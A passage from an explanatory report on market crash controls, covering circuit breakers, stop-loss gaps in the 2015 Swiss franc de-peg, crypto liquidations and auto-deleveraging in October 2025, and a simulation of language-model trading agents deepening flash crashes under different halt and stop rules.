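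Critics cited by the CFA Institute argue that circuit breakers suit China poorly because individual investors do so much of the trading and may panic when they cannot sell. That may have contributed, but the US market had a similar sequence of halts in 1997 with a different investor base. China's rule against selling shares on the day they were bought, described in Astro Awani's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets*, may have mattered as much. Anyone who bought after the first pause had to hold the shares overnight, whether or not the market closed early, which probably deterred some short-term buyers who might have slowed the fall.

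During the halts, most US exchanges also accepted new orders for the reopening auctions. All the S&P 500 stocks were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Since October 2020, index futures have resumed trading five minutes before shares, so traders have a current market price when the auctions begin. This fits Magnani and Munro's result that a pause is more useful when investors can learn something reliable during it.

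### Published thresholds

A published threshold can change how traders behave, because they can see how close the price is and act before it gets there. The evidence is strongest for thresholds that end trading for the day. Traders in the laboratory hurried when the market might close, and in both markets where the closing threshold was just beyond the threshold for the first pause, prices reached it soon after trading resumed. There is much less evidence that a 15-minute pause has this effect. It is also uncertain how often early selling causes a halt that would not have happened otherwise, since there was no effect on prices in the laboratory and real crashes have other causes.

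In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC cited China's experience and proposed raising the first US threshold from 7% to 10%. The working group rejected the proposal after March 2020, and its one member who had also sat on the subcommittee agreed with the rejection.

Another option is to base the halt on something other than the price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical study, predicts a weaker magnet effect if volatility triggers the halt instead of a price level. Chen suggests looking for direct signs of disorderly trading. Traders might learn to anticipate these triggers too, though they are harder to track than the fall in an index.

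Exchange officials could also decide case by case, so traders would have no exact threshold to act on. Ackert and colleagues cite later work by Subrahmanyam in which such halts can be more effective because officials can use more information than a fixed rule does. However, firms cannot prepare for an unpublished rule as thoroughly as for a published one. The systems that distribute US share prices test the market-wide halts four times a year, and brokers can use these tests to check that their software stops and restarts correctly.

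## Stop-loss orders and forced liquidations

A stop-loss order sells an asset once its price falls to a trigger level, so unlike a circuit breaker, it changes what the investor holds. A forced liquidation is a similar sale that a broker or exchange makes when a customer's collateral runs low. Either can limit a loss, but both need buyers when buyers may be scarce, and the sale itself can push the price down further.

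### When a stop raises returns

Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, judge a stop by its stopping premium, which is a portfolio's expected return with the stop minus its expected return without it. Their rule moves all the money into a safe asset when the portfolio's return over a set window falls below a threshold, and moves it back after a single period with a good enough return. The two portfolios differ only while the money is out, so

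stopping premium = *p* × (safe return − portfolio's expected return while stopped out)

where *p* is the share of time the money spends in the safe asset.

If returns follow a random walk, past losses don't help predict future returns, so the portfolio's expected return is the same after a stop as at any other time. Suppose shares earn 6 percentage points a year more than the safe asset, and the stop keeps the money out of shares 20% of the time. The stopping premium is then −1.2 points a year. If shares have a volatility of 20%, the stop reduces the portfolio's volatility to about 18%. But an investor who always kept 80% of the money in shares would give up the same 1.2 points and have a volatility of 16%.

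Momentum can reverse this result. Let ρ be the correlation between one month's return and the next. After a month that was one standard deviation below average, the expected return for the next month is lower by ρ times the monthly volatility. If that reduction is larger than the premium that shares earn over the safe asset, the money is better off out of the market. Kaminski and Lo show that a stop with reasonable settings raises the expected return if

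ρ ≥ premium / volatility

with all three measured over periods of the same length. A portfolio with a premium and a volatility of 10% a year each has a ratio of 1 over a year and 0.29 over a month, so its monthly returns would need a correlation of 0.29. When returns tend to reverse instead, a stop usually lowers the expected return because it sells before the rebound.

A stop can also help if the market switches between good and bad states. In the paper's estimates for US share futures, the good state returns 22.3% a year and the bad one −39.0%. If the safe asset earns about 1%, the stop raises returns when the market is in the bad state for at least 34% of the time the stop keeps the investor out. The estimates appear to put the market in the bad state 28% of the time overall, so the stop has to pick bad periods only a little better than chance.

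Kaminski and Lo tested their rule on daily prices of S&P 500 futures from January 1993 to November 2011, with US Treasury futures as the safer asset. Stops based on a few days of returns mostly lowered the average return, but those based on months of returns often raised it, in one case by 1.5 percentage points a year while cutting volatility by 5 points. The test excludes trading costs, which would reduce returns most for the stops based on a few days. Part of the gain came from the bonds, which tended to do well after long periods of losses in shares, so a stop that moved into cash might have gained less.

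In a later thesis on US shares, Dai (2021) found that stop-loss rules earned less on average than an optimised benchmark portfolio but reduced the risk of large losses, especially in falling markets.

### A price that skipped the stops

A stop-loss order normally becomes an order to sell at the best available price, which can be far below the trigger. On 15 January 2015, at 9:30 GMT, the Swiss National Bank stopped defending its floor of 1.20 francs per euro. According to a client note from the broker AvaTrade, quoted in MQL5's *SNBomb*, there were no buyers near 1.20, and the euro dropped to between 0.95 and 1.00 francs and then to between 0.85 and 0.90. Buyers returned at 1.03 to 1.04.

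For a trader who had bought *Q* euros, the loss has two parts:

loss = *Q* × (purchase price − trigger) + *Q* × (trigger − fill)

The loss on a position closed by a stop-loss order is the planned loss plus the gap between the trigger price and the fill price (the price at which the order actually trades). The stop therefore limits the total loss only if something limits the gap. If the fill price has no lower bound, the worst case is the same as without a stop.

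In *Eurchf 15.01.2015* (2015), a post on the forum of the Swiss broker Dukascopy, an anonymous trader said he had a stop at 1.1998 on a position of 12 million, and that his bank filled it at 1.0050. Nobody has verified his story, but the loss he reported, about 2.4 million, is close to the 2.34 million francs that a gap of 0.1948 francs would produce on 12 million euros.

If he had bought at 1.2010, his planned loss would have been 14,400 francs. The table shows how much more he would have lost at other prices from that day.

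| Fill price | Where the price comes from | Loss beyond the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1998 | The trigger | None |
| 1.0450 | AvaTrade's price for its clients | 1.86 million francs |
| 1.0050 | The forum post | 2.34 million francs |
| 0.8500 | Near the bottom of the range in AvaTrade's note | 4.20 million francs |
| 0.5696 | Lowest quote received by the broker FXCM | 7.56 million francs |

The stop probably added to his loss. If he had sold at 1.035, after buyers returned, he would have lost 360,000 francs less.

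A stop-limit order, which does not sell below a chosen price, would have avoided the worst fills. But with a limit of 1.19, it would have left him still holding the euros with the price at 1.035. Such an order works better when the price soon recovers than when the fall is permanent, and nobody knows at the time whether the price will recover.

Tight stops can encourage larger positions. Suppose two traders buy euros at 1.2010 francs and each plan to risk 10,000 francs. The first sets a stop 0.001 francs below the purchase price and buys 10 million euros, while the second sets it 0.05 francs below and buys 200,000. If both sell at 1.0050, the first loses 1.96 million francs and the second loses 39,200. The central bank's promise made the tight stop look safe, because the euro was already close to the floor.

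A trader can limit the loss more reliably by basing the position size on a pessimistic fill price instead of the trigger price. With a purchase at 1.2010, a maximum loss of 100,000 francs and an assumed worst fill of 0.85, the largest position is about 285,000 euros. The loss can still exceed the maximum if the order fills below 0.85.

### When the customer cannot pay

Currency brokers let customers trade with mostly borrowed money. If the trader on the forum had deposited 2% of his position, he would have had about 288,000 francs in the account and owed more than 2 million after the sale. David Johnson, a director of the New Zealand broker Excel Markets, said that when a client cannot cover a loss, "it is passed onto us" (Fortune, 2015).

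FXCM's clients owed it $225 million, and IG Group lost nearly $50 million, according to another Fortune article (2015). FXCM survived with a $300 million rescue loan, but the British broker Alpari became insolvent. The clients' stops were also part of these brokers' protection, because a customer who sells in time can repay the broker.

FXCM had its own circuit breaker, which stopped new quotes and trading within ten seconds of the announcement, according to Euromoney's *Circuit breakers*. This kept clients from trading at absurd prices such as 0.5696, but the circuit breaker could not close positions that were already losing money.

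Many of the usual buyers had withdrawn from the market. *Judgment day* (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used trading records that identify algorithmic orders, and found that algorithms withdrew and added volatility that carried no information. The Swiss National Bank also stayed out at first. *Algos all go?*, a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, attributes part of the problem to algorithms responding in similar ways, much as trading firms did in the flash crash of 2010.

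An option to sell euros at 1.19 would have protected the trader better than a stop, because the option's seller must pay the difference between 1.19 and the market price, however far the price falls. But the trader has to pay for the option in advance, and the protection depends on the seller remaining solvent. It was also too late to buy one after the announcement, because trading in Swiss franc options practically stopped, according to a Bank of England study summarised in niepelt.ch's *How Derivatives Markets Responded to the De-Pegging of the Swiss Franc*.

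### How one stop triggers the next

The Swiss franc moved because of news, but a price can also fall because stop-loss orders trigger one another. CME's stop logic function is meant to interrupt this chain. *Stop-Loss Orders and Price Cascades in Currency Markets* (Osler, 2002) includes Deutsche Bank's description of a case from 7 March 2002, when the dollar fell by more than 3% against the yen without any news. Selling pushed the dollar below 130.50 yen, which triggered a first wave of stop-loss orders, and a second wave followed below 130. Once the dollar was below 129.80, it fell to 129.40 within seconds.

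How far a chain goes depends on two quantities: how much a sale moves the price, and how many orders the move triggers. Suppose selling $10 million lowers the price by 0.1%, and each fall of 0.1% triggers another $5 million of stop-loss sales. Every dollar sold then triggers 50 cents of further selling. If λ is this ratio, an initial forced sale of *V* leads to total forced sales of

*V* / (1 − λ)

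If each dollar of sales triggers another λ dollars of sales, an initial $10 million grows to a total of $20 million when λ is 0.5 and $100 million when it is 0.9. At 1 or more, the chain continues until the stops run out or new buyers arrive. Both the number of stops and the price impact of each sale can change during a crash. When buyers withdraw, each sale moves the price further, so λ rises even if the number of stops is unchanged.

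Osler looked for such chains in currency prices. To learn where traders placed their stops, she first examined 9,655 orders worth more than $55 billion from the books of the Royal Bank of Scotland between August 1999 and April 2000. About 43% were stop-loss orders. The rest were take-profit orders, which sell after a rise or buy after a fall and so tend to slow a price move.

Stop-loss and take-profit orders both clustered at or near round numbers. Stop-loss sell orders tended to be just below a round number, and stop-loss buy orders just above it. Of the stop-loss buy orders the bank executed, 14.3% had a price ending in 01 to 10, compared with 6.9% ending in 90 to 99. Take-profit orders were more often exactly at the round number.

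Osler then examined minute-by-minute quotes for the dollar against the mark, yen and pound from January 1996 to April 1998. She compared price moves near round numbers with moves near arbitrary ones and found three patterns:

- Prices moved unusually fast after reaching levels where stop-loss orders cluster.
- The response to stop-loss clusters was larger than the response to take-profit clusters.
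- It also lasted longer, for hours in most cases but not for days.

The second and third patterns matter most. A single batch of stop-loss orders could explain a brief acceleration, but a larger and longer response suggests that some batches triggered others.

The evidence is indirect. The order records begin more than a year after the price data end, so the study assumes that traders placed their stops in the same way throughout. Osler thought two other explanations, central bank intervention and chaotic price behaviour, were unlikely, but she does not claim that stops are the main cause of large currency moves.

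Technical analysts also often use round numbers as "support" and "resistance" levels, where they expect a price move to stall. Osler (2001) argues that clusters of orders help explain why prices behave unusually at these levels. A program that puts its stop just below a popular support level is therefore likely to sell at the same time as many others. Claude's stop-loss prices in Alpha Arena, such as $106,361, were not round, but many accounts using the same model and data could still place their stops close together.

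The best-known example of such selling is portfolio insurance, which large investors used before the US stock market crash of October 1987. To keep a portfolio above a minimum value, programs sold as prices fell. In the usual account, a first fall triggered sales, which lowered prices further and triggered more sales. Osler cites theoretical work in which other investors, who did not know how much of the selling was automatic, could mistake it for a sign of bad news and sell too.

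### From low collateral to auto-deleveraging

A trader on a perpetual futures exchange does not have to choose a stop, because the exchange sets one. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives an example in which each contract starts at $100.

1. A trader deposits $1,000 and buys 100 contracts worth $10,000. A fall of 10% would use up the whole deposit.
2. The exchange sets a margin threshold at a fall of 9%. If the price reaches $91, it automatically sells the contracts. A sale at $91 leaves $100 of the deposit.
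3. If the price drops suddenly and the exchange can sell only at $88, the loss is $1,200. The deposit covers $1,000, and the exchange's insurance fund normally pays the other $200.
4. If many accounts fail at once and the fund runs out, the exchange closes the positions of traders who are making money and uses part of their profits to cover the shortfall. This is auto-deleveraging.

The loss formula from the Swiss franc case applies here too. The planned loss is $900, and the $3 gap on 100 contracts adds $300.

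In the last step, auto-deleveraging, the exchange might choose a trader who sold 100 contracts at $100 and has a profit of $1,200 at the current price of $88. It closes the position at $90, so the trader keeps $1,000 and the other $200 covers the shortfall. Unlike an ordinary liquidation, this does not push the price down, because the exchange matches the losing position directly with the winning one and sends no order to the market.

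Forced closures can harm traders who did nothing wrong. Some of them hold a short position only to offset coins they own, so when the exchange closes it, they are exposed to any further fall in price. A trading agent's hard limits might not detect the change, because pre-trade checks examine only the orders the agent sends, and the exchange closes the position without one. The agent's software has to compare its record of positions with the exchange's and recalculate its risk whenever they differ.

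The crypto exchange Huobi introduced auto-deleveraging in 2015. Most exchanges now use a rule from BitMEX, another crypto exchange, that ranks winning positions by profit multiplied by leverage and closes the highest-ranked first. According to Chitra, exchanges with this rule handle well over 95% of trading in perpetual futures.

### 10 October 2025

On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. According to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*, Bitcoin fell from $122,574 to $104,783, a drop of 14.5%. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) puts forced liquidations at more than $19 billion in about a day, and the law firm Seward & Kissel counts at least 1.6 million liquidated accounts.

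The $19 billion is the value of the positions that exchanges closed, not the amount that traders lost. If the average position was ten times its collateral, the collateral totaled about $1.9 billion. The $19 billion figure is also uncertain. Independent Reserve, an Australian crypto exchange, says it may be too low. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) points out that Binance, the largest crypto exchange, no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, so outsiders cannot easily check the figure.

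Claude's Bitcoin position in Alpha Arena, which began on Hyperliquid later that month, would have lost about a tenth of the account if its stop-loss order had filled as planned. If the price had suddenly fallen 14.5% before the stop order could fill, the loss would have been about 95% of the account.

Hyperliquid publishes every trade, including forced ones, so researchers can study part of the crash in detail. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) uses these records to estimate λ, the further selling that each dollar of forced sales triggered. The steepest hour of the fall ended at 20:50 UTC. λ was 0.03 the day before, about 0.20 in the half-hour after 20:50, and 0.14 in the following 50 minutes. At 0.20, the further selling totals only a quarter of the initial amount. Nearly 88% of the forced selling after 20:50 took place within 30 minutes, which looks more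 like one large shock than a long chain of forced sales.

A second estimate in the paper is weaker because it treats all forced sales in the first 30 minutes as the initial shock, although some of them had probably triggered others. Forced sales in the open market came to $644 million in that half-hour and $733 million in total, which implies a λ of 0.12.

The low ratio also depended on Hyperliquid's backstop, a fund that takes over failing positions without selling them in the open market. The fund absorbed 63% of the forced selling. In the worst minute, 21:19 UTC, the exchange liquidated $641 million of positions, but only $64 million of that reached the market. Garcia Seuma predicts a higher λ on exchanges without such a fund.

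The estimate covers only one exchange. A forced sale on Hyperliquid can lower the price on Binance, trigger liquidations there and push the price on Hyperliquid down again, but λ does not include that loop. The study therefore does not show how much of the fall across all exchanges came from a cascade.

Garcia Seuma also compared seven crypto crashes between 2022 and 2025. Neither leverage beforehand nor the price impact of trades, alone or combined, predicted how severe a crash would be. A stop condition based on these measures would probably not have given a useful warning, though a limit on an account's own leverage would still have reduced that account's loss.

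Traders later argued about how Hyperliquid had used auto-deleveraging. The exchange made nearly 35,000 of these forced closures across more than 19,000 accounts. Chitra estimates that failed accounts left a shortfall of about $100 million, and that the exchange took $45 million to $52 million more of winning traders' profits than it needed to cover the shortfall. Chitra reconstructed these estimates from incomplete public data, and had already revised an earlier version after critics objected that it counted losses against traders' whole accounts instead of their profits.

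Chitra prefers a pro-rata rule, which takes the same percentage of profit from every winner. If two traders have profits of $1,000 and $500 and the shortfall is $300, they pay $200 and $100. Under the usual ranking, the first trader in line could pay the full $300. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) proposes choosing positions by the risk they pose to the exchange. None of these rules can remove the shortfall once the accounts have failed.

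### The price that triggers a liquidation

A liquidation rule needs a price for the trader's collateral as well as for the position. Binance accepted as collateral USDe, a token designed to stay at $1, and BNSOL and wBETH, which represent holdings of the cryptocurrencies Solana and Ether and normally follow their prices. According to The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*, Binance valued all three at the prices on its own exchange. During the crash, USDe fell to $0.65 there but barely moved on Curve, a decentralised exchange.

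Suppose a trader has a $100,000 position backed by 10,000 USDe, and the exchange liquidates when the collateral is worth less than 8% of the position. At $1 per token, the collateral is worth 10% of the position. If the token falls to $0.65, the collateral is worth only 6.5%, so the exchange liquidates the position even if the position itself has not lost value. This resembles a false halt but does more harm, because the trader cannot simply resume with the same position.

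Haseeb Qureshi, a managing partner at the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, blamed Binance's price feed for liquidations of this kind. Others suggested that the feed had caused the whole crash. Binance replied in its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* that the market reached its low between 21:20 and 21:21 UTC, while the tokens lost their pegs severely only after 21:36.

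The times come from Binance's own records, but they fit the data from Hyperliquid, where most of the forced selling was over by 21:20. The feed is therefore unlikely to have started the crash, although the word "severely" does not rule out smaller errors before 21:36. The feed could still have caused wrongful liquidations afterwards. Binance paid about $283 million to customers affected by the fall in the three tokens, and two days later announced another $300 million for liquidated customers, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025).

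Some prices on Binance were wrong for a different reason. The token ATOM briefly fell from $4 to $0.001. The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) reports that Binance attributed such falls partly to orders left on the exchange years earlier. These old bids acted like the one-cent stub quotes in 2010. A stop-loss order on ATOM filled at one of them would have sold the token for almost nothing.

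Binance afterwards changed how it values the collateral by adding the tokens' redemption price (the amount a holder can exchange them for) to its price index and setting a minimum price for USDe, according to CoinGape's *Binance to Compensate Users After Ethena’s USDe Depeg During Crypto Market Crash*. The minimum prevents a brief local drop from triggering liquidations. But if USDe lost its backing, the minimum would overvalue the collateral and delay sales that the exchange needed to make. A median of prices from several independent exchanges would be safer in this respect, since it would ignore a drop on one exchange and still follow a collapse on all of them.

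## Language-model traders in a simulated crash

In a simulation, researchers can repeat the same shock under different stop conditions, which is impossible in a real market. Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena of Texas A&M University tested such rules in the preprint *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, using simulated agents that mimic how language models trade. The agents caused some crashes and deepened others. A rule that stopped agents from trading after a 3% loss limited the damage from falling prices, while a rule that sold their shares at the same loss usually led to a collapse.

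### How three models traded 300 shares

Wang and Saxena first measured how individual models respond to news and prices. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same 108 market snapshots three times each. In every snapshot, the model held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon Mobil and could buy, sell or hold. The stock's price had changed by one of nine amounts, from −6% to +6%, over the previous five minutes, and the position was either new or 3% below its purchase price. Half of the snapshots included a fake, unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

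DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold in 77% of cases. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Without the headline, the models behaved differently:

- Luna never traded.
- DeepSeek sold after large falls if its position was already losing money, in 89% of cases after a 6% fall.
- Gemini bought after falls in up to 67% of cases if its position was new, but sold in up to 33% if it was losing money.

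Changing the headline or prompt made little difference. Wang and Saxena also tried headlines about a profit warning and a chief executive's resignation, and a longer prompt in which analysts summarised the market and a risk manager urged caution. For every headline and prompt, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20.

The models also saw four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three always sold on a fake press release from 2000 that had cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold on a false 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions on these two, usually because the news was unconfirmed. On a fake 2022 tweet from the drug company Eli Lilly, Gemini sold in 97% of cases, DeepSeek in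 25% and Luna in none.

The Associated Press tweet named Barack Obama, but Wang and Saxena replaced his name with "the President". When they kept the name, Gemini sold in 28% of cases, compared with 96% without it, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the news a hoax. Those replies probably drew on training data about the event, which would not help Gemini with a new hoax.

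### The simulated market

The simulated market has one stock, worth $100 throughout, and runs for an hour in one-second steps. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference. Each share of net selling lowers the price by $0.0004 at first, and by up to five times as much when prices are volatile.

Each agent manages 300 shares for one retail investor and makes a decision every 240 seconds, at staggered times. Wang and Saxena based this interval on the time TradingAgents, a popular open-source system, took to reach a decision. The simulated agents buy or sell without calling a language model, using the probabilities measured in the first experiment, given the latest price change, the headline and their own profit or loss.

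Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks begins:

1. The fake SEC headline appears and reaches each agent with a probability of 14/15. Without any agents, it lowers the price by 0.1%.
2. A program sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes. Without agents, the price falls 2.6%.
3. A program sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, which produces a fall of 9.2% without agents. This "outside crash" is about as deep as the one in May 2010.

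The size of each fall depends on how fast investors sell. If they sell *f* shares a second, the price falls until value traders buy *f* shares a second, which happens at *f*/80 dollars below $100. The formula gives a fall of $2.50 for the smaller program, which sells 200 shares a second, and $9.17 for the larger one, which sells 733.

### Crashes without controls

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%. After the fake headline, a flash crash occurred in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents of any of the three models, one occurred in every run.

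Two hundred agents hold only 60,000 shares, half as many as the smaller program sells, but they sell them within one four-minute cycle. If 14 in 15 see the headline and sell, they sell an average of 233 shares a second. By the formula, that rate lowers the price by only $2.92. The price falls further because each agent sells its 300 shares in a single order, several orders can arrive close together, and the resulting volatility increases the effect of each sale on the price. When 200 agents divided their sales into four smaller orders, they never caused a crash. With 400 agents, the average rate alone gives a fall of $5.83, and every run still crashed.

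In one run with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price stayed at $100 until their orders arrived, then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. Investors with 400 such agents lost 5.2% of their holdings on average. Someone who bet on a fall before posting the headline could have profited without hacking any agents.

The price shocks involved no false news. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the smaller sell program became a flash crash in 94% of runs, because the agents sold once their positions were losing money. In the outside crash, 200 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 13.8%, 400 to 17.3%, and 800 to 23.7%. Gemini agents bought part of the dip, but 800 of them still deepened the fall to 11.6%. Luna agents had no effect because they do not trade on price changes alone.

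Each of these probabilities comes from only nine answers per market state, so Wang and Saxena resampled the answers 30 times. The outside crash with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between 15.8% and 18.1% in most samples, but the Gemini results were much less stable. With 800 Gemini agents, the smaller sell program caused a crash in anywhere from none to all of the runs, depending on the sample.

### Three controls

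Wang and Saxena then tested three controls that work in code outside the model:

1. A freeze. If the price falls within 60 seconds by more than three standard deviations of its normal one-minute movement, the code blocks new orders from the agents for ten minutes.
2. Hard limits. No agent can hold more than 300 shares, and an agent that has lost more than 3% of a full position must stop trading. It keeps its shares.
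3. A second source. An agent can act on a headline only if another source confirms it.

The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Controls | Fake headline | Smaller sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
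| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze helped with all three shocks because it took effect after the first sharp fall, when most of the agents' orders had not yet reached the market. The freeze is also very sensitive. Random noise in this market has a standard deviation of at most about $0.08 a minute, so three standard deviations is at most $0.23. When one agent sells 300 shares, the price falls by $0.12, so two or three such sales in quick succession can start a freeze.

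The hard limits stopped the agents from deepening the outside crash. One reason is that how much DeepSeek sells when prices fall depends on its losses. Wang and Saxena measured this selling at a loss of 3%, the same loss at which the limit stops an agent. A model that sold heavily at a loss of 1% could do more harm before the limit stopped it. The limits were less effective after the headline because agents sold before they had lost anything. In runs with 400 agents, 6% still crashed.

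Requiring a second source prevented the headline crash but did not protect against the price shocks. The requirement also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for a random half of 400 agents, 88% of headline runs crashed, although none did if the freeze and hard limits were also in place. Checking the source's name would probably not have stopped any of the four real hoaxes, which came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service.

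### Halting or selling at a 3% loss

The result depended heavily on what happened when an agent reached the 3% loss threshold. When Wang and Saxena replaced the halt with a stop-loss that sold the agent's shares, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, with 50 runs for each combination of the three shocks and three models. The 50 exceptions may have been the runs with Luna agents and the smaller sell program, since Luna does not sell on price changes and the 2.6% fall caused by the program is too small to trigger the stops.

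A halt stops an agent from placing further orders, whereas a stop-loss adds a sale when the price is already falling. The first stop-loss sales pushed other agents past their thresholds, which triggered more sales. The freeze could not interrupt this because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. Even with the freeze on, all 150 runs of the outside crash ended in a collapse.

The agents' similarity probably made the collapse larger. If 400 agents all bought at about $100, their stops are all near $97. Together the agents would sell 120,000 shares, which would lower the price by $48 at the initial price impact if value traders had no time to respond. Real investors buy at different prices, so their stops would be more spread out. Wang and Saxena's robustness tests varied position sizes but not purchase prices.

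Halting has a drawback that the main experiment doesn't show, because the stock is always worth $100 and an investor who holds through the crash gets the value back. Wang and Saxena also tested true bad news that cut the stock's value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below its new value, and their investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

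Selling can still be better for a single investor, though. If the stock's value falls from $100 to $92 and a stop-loss order fills at $97, the investor saves $5 a share compared with holding. Each owner may therefore prefer a stop-loss even though they would all be better off if everyone used a halt. A halt also may not prevent a sale if the agent holds shares bought with borrowed money, because its broker may sell them when the collateral runs low.

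### Why the exchange pause did not start

Wang and Saxena also added the price bands that US exchanges use for large stocks, set 5% above and below the five-minute average price. In 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, the fake headline never triggered a trading pause.

The agents sold too slowly to trigger the bands. Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The average over the last five minutes is then $96.80, which puts the lower band at $91.96, so the price is still just inside the band after an 8% drop. In the simulation with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 8.2% and the agents' investors lost 4.8% of their holdings.

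Trading did pause in the outside crash, about twice per run. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the pauses reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%. Adding the freeze and hard limits reduced it to 9.2%, the same as without agents.

Faster agents would trigger a pause more easily but could also do more damage. Without price bands, 400 DeepSeek agents that decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240 deepened the outside crash to 35.9%, because they could react while prices were still falling.

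### False halts in a calm market

The freeze also took effect in hours without a shock, because the agents' own trades could move the price far enough to trigger it. The table shows the average number of false halts per calm hour with 400 agents.

| Model | Freeze at three standard deviations | Freeze at five |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Gemini had more false halts because it buys after price falls and so moves the price more. At ten minutes each, 2.4 false halts an hour block its agents for up to 24 minutes. At that rate, there would be about 16 false halts in a US trading day of six and a half hours.

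The looser threshold of five standard deviations still gave good protection. With it, the freeze and hard limits together kept the fall in every shock within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents. An owner could probably accept this threshold to avoid most of DeepSeek's false halts, but Gemini would still have one every 40 minutes.

The hard limits also restricted ordinary trading. With the freeze and a cap of 300 shares, Gemini agents traded 4.1% of their holdings per calm hour, compared with 9.8% without controls. The cap equalled their starting position, so they could not buy. Raising the cap to 600 shares returned their trading to 9.8% and changed the deepest falls under the hard limits by at most 0.1 percentage points.

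### How much the assumptions matter

Wang and Saxena varied one assumption at a time, using DeepSeek's behaviour in most of the tests. The table shows some of the results. The rate in the main setting is 93% here, rather than the earlier 92%, because these tests used fewer runs.

| Setting | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Outside crash, no agents | Outside crash, 400 agents |
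|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | 93% | 100% | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Half the price impact | 13% | 100% | 9.3% | 15.7% |
| Headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Decision cycles of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% | 9.2% | 14.1% |

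The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends on how much selling the market can absorb. In the simulation, selling about $12 million of stock over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, as might happen in a thinly traded stock. But the models' decisions were about three of the largest US companies, whose shares are much easier to sell. In markets two, five and ten times as deep, 600, 1,500 and 3,000 agents still caused a crash in at least 96% of headline runs. The retail broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026, so 1,500 would be about 1% of them, though they would all have to hold the same stock and react alike.

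The shared decision cycle is the most important assumption. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, only 13% of headline runs with 400 agents crashed, because value traders had more time to absorb the sales. With 600 agents, 97% of runs still crashed. Random delays could therefore reduce the risk, though a large enough group of agents can still cause a crash.

A more varied set of prompts helped less. Wang and Saxena told the agents to act as long-term savers, momentum traders, value investors, cautious retirees or day traders. The savers and value investors held their shares after the headline, so 200 DeepSeek agents rarely caused a crash. However, 400 always did. The prompts also created a new risk with Luna, which sold when prices fell if it was told to act as a momentum trader. In every run, 400 Luna agents with the five prompts turned the smaller sell program into a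 crash.

Using measured probabilities instead of live models seems to have made little difference. In a check with 10,003 live calls to Luna, 200 agents crashed the market in nine of ten runs, the same as in the simulation.

The effect of leaving out human traders is harder to assess, because real investors might panic and sell or see a bargain and buy. The value traders in the simulation know exactly what the stock is worth, never run out of money and never stop trading, which makes a freeze look safer than it might be. In the 2010 flash crash, shares fell further because the trading firms that paused were the ones that normally bought. In the simulation, a freeze mostly stops sellers while the value traders keep buying. If language-model agents supplied many of a market's bids, freezing them all at once could remove buyers, as the pauses did in 2010.

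Across 15 settings, the freeze and hard limits kept the deepest fall with 400 agents within 1.1 percentage points of the fall without agents. That supports using both controls when agents are mainly sellers and other buyers stay in the market.

### Copying others and reading the same news

An experiment at the US Federal Reserve seems to suggest the opposite. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found that language models were less likely than people to follow a crowd. The study repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, this time with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

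Traders dealt in an asset that was worth either 0 or 100. Each could see earlier trades, the current price and a private signal that was right 70% of the time. The models bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In a version where the price responded less to trades, the models did so in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. The models never ignored their own signal to follow the majority.

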